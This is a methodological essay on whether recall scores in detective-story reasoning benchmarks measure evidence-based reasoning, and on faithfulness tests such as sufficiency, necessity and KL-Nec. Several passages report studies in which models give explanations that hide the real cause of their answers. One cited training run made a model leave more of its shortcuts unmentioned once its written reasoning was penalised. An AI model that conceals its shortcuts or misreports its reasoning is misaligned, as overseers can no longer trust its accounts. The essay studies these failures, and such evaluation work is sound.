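Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of how well a program matches pairs of propositions. An answer with 20 evidence propositions and a reference with 13 form 260 pairs, of which at most 13 can match under a one-to-one rule. A program that rejected every pair would agree with such a matching on at least 247 of them, or 95%. A useful report gives the rates of false matches and missed matches separately, and its sample includes extra pairs from just above and below the threshold, where errors are most likely.

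Second, at least two people should label the same items independently, because some pairs are debatable. P3 ("Marsh wanted to silence Holt") implies that Holt knew something dangerous, but a strict reader would say that it doesn't state R3 ("Marsh feared that Holt would report him"). If people often disagree about such pairs, no program can agree with all of them, and the benchmark needs a clearer rule for what counts as a match.

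Raw agreement can be high by chance, so researchers often report *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of items on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ the share expected if each labelled at random but kept their own overall rate of "yes". Suppose two annotators each mark 60% of the references as recovered and agree on 84% (invented figures). Chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.52)/0.48 ≈ 0.67. If they each marked 80% as recovered, chance agreement would be 0.68, and the same 84% would give a kappa of only 0.50.

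The work is manageable. Twenty complex stories with about 13 clues each, answered by nine systems, require roughly 2,400 decisions. At half a minute per decision, each annotator would need about 20 hours, plus time to read the stories. Anyone could then reuse the labels to test a new encoder, threshold or judge.

Third, the ranking of the systems should stay much the same under reasonable changes to the scorer. Nine systems form 36 pairs, and a program can check whether the same system in each pair stays ahead with another encoder or threshold. *Kendall's tau* is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that change, divided by the total. If three pairs changed order, tau would be (33 − 3)/36 ≈ 0.83. A swap between two weak baselines would be harmless, but EVAR's lead of 1.2 points on the motives of medium stories is small enough that a different threshold might reverse it.

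A ranking that is stable across encoders can still be wrong, so it needs to be checked against human labels. The encoders could all fail to detect negation, or all give higher scores to answers that stay close to the story's wording, and so produce the same wrong order. Human labels are also needed to choose among scorers that give different results, since the scorer with the highest recall isn't necessarily the most accurate.

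## Whether a high recall score shows evidence-based reasoning

Recall compares two lists of statements. Whether a model reasoned from the evidence is a question about how it arrived at one of those lists. To get from a high score to a claim about reasoning, a reader needs four premises:

1. The reference lists what the evidence in the story supports.
2. A match means that the answer makes the same claim as the reference.
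3. A model that makes the claim has used the evidence for it.
4. Using that evidence led the model to its answer.

A match shows evidence-based reasoning only if all four conditions hold for it. If each condition held for 90% of matches, independently of the others, only about 66% of matches (0.9⁴) would show evidence-based reasoning.

### Conclusions and clues

"Marsh feared that Holt would report him" is a conclusion that a solver has to infer, while the key-card record is evidence that the story states outright. Recall of the motive and the method therefore measures whether an answer reaches the right conclusions, and recall of the clues measures whether it mentions the evidence. Neither score gives points for inferring the conclusions from the evidence.

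Fan and colleagues describe their recall of motive and method as a measure of "evidence grounding", and treat clue coverage as a separate measure of how widely a system explored the clues. But an answer could get full marks for motive and method without citing any evidence. Liu and colleagues use a better name for all three recalls, "content-recovery metrics", and count unsupported and contradicted claims separately, as measures of faithfulness. For all of these measures, GPT-5.5 reads only the model's final textual answer. Liu and colleagues write that the measures help to distinguish "faithfulness of generated reasoning", but this can only refer to reasoning written in the final answer.

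Fan and colleagues' results suggest that a model can reach many of the listed conclusions without solving the case. On their 11 complex cases, DeepSeek-V3's direct answers had a suspect accuracy of 40.7% and a motive recall of 59.4%. Suppose that suspect accuracy is the share of cases with the right culprit, and that motive recall is a per-case average. Even if the model recovered every motive statement whenever it named the right culprit, its average recall in the other cases would have to be

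(0.594 − 0.407) / (1 − 0.407) ≈ 0.32

One possible reason is that some motive statements don't mention the culprit. A model that accuses the dealer can still write that Holt had discovered the forgeries. Another is that, at the threshold of 0.5, motives that belonged to the wrong suspect counted as matches. Either way, a model that accuses the wrong person could match about a third of the motive list.

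### Whether the reference lists what the evidence supports

Detective stories suit this premise better than most texts because their writers settle the solution and plant the clues on purpose. But writers know more than their stories show. Suppose Marsh's fear is revealed only in his confession, which is in the solution and not in the text the model reads. A careful model would then leave his motive open and lose a point, while a model that assumed the usual motive would gain one. The reference list can also be too short, because a story may contain good evidence that its writer never thought of as a clue.

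Before scoring any model, benchmark authors can have someone read the story without its solution and record the sentences that support each reference statement. They can then remove any statement that has no support. GPT-5.5 could do a first pass, with the full story as the source.

Gaps in the reference's evidence are harder to fix, since nobody can list in advance every sound argument that points to Marsh. A judge who has the story could accept a good clue that the annotators left out. The score would then no longer be plain recall, because its denominator wouldn't include that clue.

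### Whether a match means the same claim

Embedding errors are one reason to doubt this premise, but the human checks in the medical studies suggest that a better matcher can remove many of them.

Even a perfect matcher would compare propositions out of context, and the same claim can support opposite conclusions. An answer might contain the sentence "Marsh's card opened the staff kitchen, so whoever stole the card wanted to frame him." The first half matches the key-card clue exactly, but it is part of an argument that Marsh is innocent.

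An answer like this would usually name the wrong culprit, so the verdict would reveal the problem. A benchmark could report recall separately for cases where the model named the right culprit. That would require no new annotation, and it would also show how much of a system's recall comes from cases it didn't solve.

### Whether a model that states a claim has used the evidence

The best argument for this premise is that a short answer is unlikely to contain many clues by chance. One of EVAR's complex stories contains about 300 facts, by the rough estimate from the biographies, and about 13 of them are annotated clues. An answer that repeated 13 random facts would include 13 × 13/300 ≈ 0.6 clues on average, and one that repeated 40 would include only 1.7. A model that mentions ten clues in a short answer is clearly selecting the details that matter.

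However, a model could recognize a clue without understanding it, because mystery writers often draw attention to their clues. If the story describes the shelf on which a tea tin stands, a model that has read many mysteries could infer that the shelf is probably important without knowing what it implies.

The premise is even weaker for motives and methods, because a model can state a conclusion without any evidence for it. Fan and colleagues checked for this in SABA, which writes hypotheses to fill gaps in its account of a story, such as a reason for a character's odd behaviour. In the logs for the complex cases, 22% of these hypotheses had no direct support in the evidence. SABA flagged 27% of the hypotheses as conflicting or weakly supported, and revised 60% of those in later rounds.

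The two groups may overlap, and Fan and colleagues don't say by how much, but their figures allow a rough bound. SABA revised 0.27 × 0.60 ≈ 16% of all its hypotheses. If the 22% describes the hypotheses before revision, then between about 6% (if every revision repaired an unsupported hypothesis) and 22% (if none did) of all hypotheses still lacked support at the end.

Fan and colleagues don't report how many unsupported hypotheses reached a final answer. In their formulas, each round adds its hypotheses to the material for the final answer, and no step deletes any. SABA could therefore fill a gap with "Marsh feared a report", never find support for it, and still get the point for matching the reference proposition.

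The 22% isn't an error rate, though, because nearly every motive is an inference, and a hypothesis without direct support may still follow from several clues together. Fan and colleagues also don't say who or what judged the support. Their results for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated common knowledge, are more worrying. Of all the hypotheses, 31% lacked support and SABA flagged only 16%, so it missed at least 15 of every 31 unsupported ones.

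EVAR's filter is meant to keep unsupported hypotheses out of the material for the final answer. But recall depends only on the final text, so a verified hypothesis and a lucky guess with the same wording score the same. The final step also receives all the claims that EVAR extracted from the story, so the model can make new, unchecked inferences from them as it writes.

A scorer can also check whether an answer uses a fact instead of only mentioning it. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, collect the atomic knowledge that a set of questions requires and measure how well models recall and apply it. In the museum case, a scorer of this kind could give credit for the key-card record only if the answer infers from it that Marsh had been in the kitchen, and not if it merely copies the record. But a model that chose Marsh first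 and worked out the inference later would still get the credit.

### Whether the evidence led to the answer

Systems that mention more clues also tend to name the right culprit more often. When Fan and colleagues removed the module that brings scattered clues together, clue coverage on the complex cases fell from 83.3% to 70.7%, and suspect accuracy fell from 79.3% to 69.8%. In their most reduced version, which also lacked the search for missing premises, coverage was 62.2% and accuracy was 61.7%.

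A model could get a high recall score by reasoning from the clues to the culprit, but it could also do so by choosing a culprit first and then mentioning the details that fit. Methods with similar clue coverage can also differ widely in their verdict scores, which measure the probability given to the culprit. On complex stories, EVAR without its adjustable budget scored only 3.1 points higher than chain-of-thought on clue coverage, but their verdict scores were 62.9 and 46.0.

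Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, use a much simpler task to show why we can't tell from the text alone whether a model reached its answer before or after its stated reasoning. They trained small networks to solve arithmetic problems with one written step, using numbers that wrap around at 97. Given 2 × 9 − 19, a network should write 18 − 19 and then the answer, 96, because −1 wraps around to 96. The network could compute 96 from its written step, or it could compute 96 directly from the question and write the step without using it, and the text would be the same in both cases.

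Wang and colleagues tested whether a network uses its written step by replacing a number in that step and letting the network continue. If 18 is changed to 50, a network that uses the step outputs 31, while one that does not use it still outputs 96. Networks trained on data with few corrupted steps used the step. Above a critical level of corruption, changing the step hardly affected the answer.

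Large language models can produce elaborate explanations that leave out the real cause of an answer, as Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman documented in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the models' reasoning could depend on cues in the prompt or on the order of the multiple-choice options. The models also made up plausible reasoning for wrong answers when the prompt steered them toward those answers. A marker who read only the explanation would have had no reason to suspect the cue.

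Training can make such omissions more common. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The figures for this run come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start.

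In a comparable run where the model's thoughts weren't visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model. Neither SABA nor EVAR was trained this way, so the percentages don't measure how often their explanations are misleading. But they show that a model's account of its work can change a great deal without the work improving.

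Defenders of recall could reply that these experiments offer the model a shortcut, such as a planted hint or a weak test, whereas a difficult whodunnit may be solvable only by working through the clues. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. Their networks ignored the written step less often when the starting problem had three operations instead of two, which made the step harder to skip. But these networks have only three layers, and detective stories do contain shortcuts, such as genre conventions.

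### Four solvers of the museum case

Each of the four premises can fail separately, so it helps to compare solvers for whom different premises fail. Suppose the museum story also contains a chemicals register showing that Marsh signed out a poisonous pigment, and a camera log showing the other three suspects elsewhere. The reference lists the three motive statements, one method statement ("Marsh put poison in Holt's tea") and the two clues about the key card and the tea tin, but it omits the register and the camera log.

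- The *rationalizer* picks Marsh because curators tend to be guilty in museum mysteries. It then looks for details that fit, and writes a full explanation with the motive, the method and both clues.
- The *copyist* repeats every odd detail in the story, including both clues. It gives no motive or method, and assigns each suspect a probability of 0.25.
- The *independent* solver works out the motive from the passages about the forgeries, and identifies Marsh from the register and the camera log. It doesn't mention the key card or the tin.
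- The *terse* solver reasons privately from both listed clues and the forgeries, but writes only "Marsh poisoned Holt's tea because he feared that she would report his forgeries."

The table assumes a perfect matcher that uses each proposition once, and a splitter that divides the terse answer into one method statement and one motive statement.

| Solver | Motive | Method | Clues | Names Marsh | Evidence led to the answer |
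|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalizer | 3/3 | 1/1 | 2/2 | Yes | No |
| Copyist | 0/3 | 0/1 | 2/2 | No | No |
| Independent | 3/3 | 1/1 | 0/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Terse | 1/3 | 1/1 | 0/2 | Yes | Yes |

Clue recall is perfect for both solvers that didn't reason from the evidence and zero for the two that did. These are extreme cases chosen to show that this can happen, and they don't show how often it does.

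The marks each solver should get depend on the purpose of the score. The rationalizer should get full marks for explanation, because its statements are all true and supported and give the reader a convincing account of the crime, but none for detection. The copyist should get some credit for careful reading. The independent solver should get full marks for both explanation and detection, and its low clue recall is a flaw in the benchmark. EVAR would also count its statements about the register and the camera log as unsupported, since neither is annotated.

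The terse solver is the hardest to mark. Its reasoning deserves full credit, but the marker sees only one sentence, which the rationalizer could also have written. That sentence deserves a low recall score as an explanation, but the score isn't evidence that the solver overlooked the clues. A benchmark could reduce this problem by explicitly asking for all the evidence.

Over many stories, we can detect the rationalizer because its guesses are often wrong. EVAR's verdict score on complex stories is 78.6, whereas spreading the probability evenly across an average of 4.5 suspects would give the culprit only about 22%. Blind guessing can't explain this, so the model must be using something in the stories, or in what it remembers of them, to identify the culprit. The verdict score doesn't show whether it is using the evidence in the explanation.

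### Asking the model to point to its evidence

HotpotQA, a 2018 question-answering benchmark, takes a more direct approach by requiring a model to give both the answer and the sentences that support it. Its questions require facts from separate passages, and its annotators marked the supporting sentences for each answer. The usual score for the sentences a model selects is F1.

In the museum case, suppose the annotators marked three sentences of an 80-sentence story, and a model cites four sentences, including two of those three. Its precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/3, so its F1 is 0.57. If it cited all 80 sentences, its recall would be 1 but its F1 would be only 0.07. The copyist therefore scores poorly, while the terse solver can get a perfect score because it only has to point to the evidence, not write about it. The program compares sentence numbers, so it needs no encoder or threshold.

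The independent solver still scores 0 unless the annotators accept more than one set of sentences. The rationalizer scores 1 because it can find the right sentences after choosing Marsh. Asking a model to point to evidence therefore tests whether it can find support for an answer, but not whether it relied on that support to reach it.

On HotpotQA, SABA's F1 for supporting sentences was 73.5, against 73.2 for Graph of Thoughts, the strongest of the existing systems. EVAR scored 74.1, against 72.7 for Graph of Thoughts in the same experiment. These leads are much smaller than the roughly 6 points by which both systems led in clue coverage on complex detective cases. The tasks are too different to treat this as a contradiction, but neither paper shows a similarly large advantage on the measure that scores cited evidence directly.

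The same test would be easy to add to EVAR's benchmark. EVAR already records which sentence each of its evidence claims comes from. The other systems would need an instruction to cite sentence numbers, and the annotators would need to link each clue to its place in the story.

### Taking the evidence away

Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, go further and test what happens to the answer when the evidence changes. Their models read short descriptions of where objects are, answer a question about two of them, and cite the sentences they used. Two more runs then test those citations:

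- *Sufficiency*: the model gets only the cited sentences, and scores 1 if it gives the same answer as before.
- *Necessity*: the model gets the description without the cited sentences, and scores 1 if it replies "don't know".

Their faithfulness score is the average of the two. They use it, with other signals, to decide when a model should redraw the description as a grid before answering.

A model that has to pick a suspect in a whodunnit won't reply "don't know". EVAR already asks for a probability for every suspect, so an evaluator could instead measure how far Marsh's probability falls. The values in this table are invented.

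| What the model reads | Rationalizer: probability of Marsh | Terse solver: probability of Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| The full story | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Only the cited sentences | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| The story without the cited sentences | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| The story without equally many other sentences | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Both solvers pass the sufficiency test. The rationalizer fails the necessity test because it didn't need the key card or the tin to pick the curator. The control in the last row shows that the terse solver's drop comes from losing those particular sentences, not from having a shorter story.

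Sufficiency is the easier test to pass for the wrong reason, because if every cited sentence is about Marsh, the selection itself suggests who is guilty. Reporting the two results separately would therefore be better than averaging them. The rationalizer would average 0.5, but so would a model that cites one necessary sentence and leaves out another, which is a different fault.

Unlike recall, these tests need no reference list, which is a major advantage when a story has several sound ways to identify the culprit. If the independent solver cites the register and the camera log, the evaluator removes those.

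The necessity test can also wrongly fail a good solver on those same stories. Suppose the terse solver cites the key card and the tin, and the evaluator removes both. A good solver would identify Marsh again from the register and the camera log, and so fail the test. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to remove every independent line of evidence, which again requires somebody to know them all. A model that remembers the published solution would also fail, but rightly so.

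Rajpal and colleagues compared their faithfulness score with ratings from three annotators, who rated 240 answers from 1 to 5, 60 for each combination of two models and two datasets. The rank correlations between the automatic scores and the average ratings ranged from 0.52 to 0.66, where 1 would mean that both put the answers in the same order. Agreement among the annotators was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

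This is useful support, but the annotators judged each answer from the text and the sentences it cited, without seeing what the model did when those sentences were missing. The correlation shows that the score roughly follows how faithful an answer looks to a reader, and the rationalizer's answer would look faithful too.

### Testing whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

Removing evidence from the story shows whether the model needed it. It doesn't show whether the reasoning that the model wrote down had any influence on the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, study this second question. They distinguish three properties of a written chain of reasoning:

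- It is *sufficient* if the answer can be predicted from the reasoning alone.
- It is *complete* if the prompt adds almost nothing to that prediction, so that no hidden influence bypasses the reasoning.
- It is *necessary* if changing the reasoning changes the answer.

A chain can have one of these properties without the others. The rationalizer's explanation is sufficient, because anyone who reads it would predict Marsh, but it isn't necessary. Jia and colleagues say that necessity can't be determined from a transcript and requires an intervention, so recall, like any other score computed from the text alone, can't measure it.

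One of their measures, KL-Nec, compares the model's probabilities for each answer with and without access to its reasoning:

KL-Nec = Σ *p*(*a* | prompt, reasoning) · ln [ *p*(*a* | prompt, reasoning) / *p*(*a* | prompt) ]

The sum covers all possible answers. Suppose a model gives Marsh a probability of 0.9 with its reasoning and 0.5 without it, and treat the other suspects as one alternative. KL-Nec is then

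0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

If the probability without the reasoning were 0.85, KL-Nec would be only 0.01, which suggests that the reasoning made little difference. These probabilities are invented too.

Jia and colleagues checked their measures on two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. They added hints to difficult multiple-choice questions and kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Four language models then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of Qwen's cases and 54.3% of DeepSeek's, so the researchers treated Qwen as the more faithful model. KL-Nec ranked DeepSeek higher, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that KL-Nec is unreliable on its own.

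The wrong ranking may instead show that acknowledging an influence is different from depending on one's written reasoning, as Jia and colleagues' definitions allow. Suppose Qwen writes "the hint says B, so I choose B". If the evaluator blocks the reasoning, Qwen can still use the hint in the prompt to choose B. Qwen was honest about the hint but didn't need the written reasoning to reach its answer, so a low KL-Nec would be correct.

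Their preferred measure of necessity uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each word of the prompt and the reasoning. The score is the reasoning's share of the total sensitivity. It ranked the two models as expected, but a random ranking of two models would be right half the time. The sensitivities are also summed over words, so longer reasoning may get a larger share just because it has more words.

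Jia and colleagues' training experiments are better evidence that mentioning an influence and relying on it can vary separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in two ways, then tested it with wrong hints, which it had never seen in training. With ordinary training, the model mentioned the hints less and less as training went on. With a modified method, in which only the reasoning text directly shaped the updates, the model's reasoning contained the hint in about 90% of the cases where it followed one. A score based on mentions would have been much higher for the second version, although both versions followed the hints about equally often.

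These measures need care when applied to a detective benchmark, because SABA and EVAR's scorers read the final answer, which often names the culprit first. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the name can't have influenced the choice. The evaluator would have to test any reasoning that came before the name, and that reasoning isn't fully available for many commercial models. The gradient measure also requires access to the model's internal parameters.

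*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) examines individual steps instead of the whole chain. It first determines which earlier steps logically support each later one, then measures how much the model's prediction of that later step also depends on other earlier steps. Suppose a model writes that curators are usually guilty in these stories, then argues from the key card and the tin that Marsh did it. If deleting the remark about curators makes the model less likely to name Marsh, even though both clues are still there, the answer depends on more than the clues cited for it.

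Across mathematical and multi-step question-answering tasks, the model's predictions tended to be more uncertain when the final answer had this kind of hidden dependence. The dependence was only weakly or inconsistently associated with correctness, so looking only at the cases a model solved would not reliably remove explanations that misreport what the answer depended on.

The method in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* can find the step where an explanation and the model's behaviour diverge, which a single score for the whole chain can't do. But it measures only what the earlier steps add when the model already has the problem. If the rationalizer picks Marsh directly from the story and its written steps have no effect, there is no dependence on those steps to measure. An evaluator would still have to remove the clues from the story to detect this.
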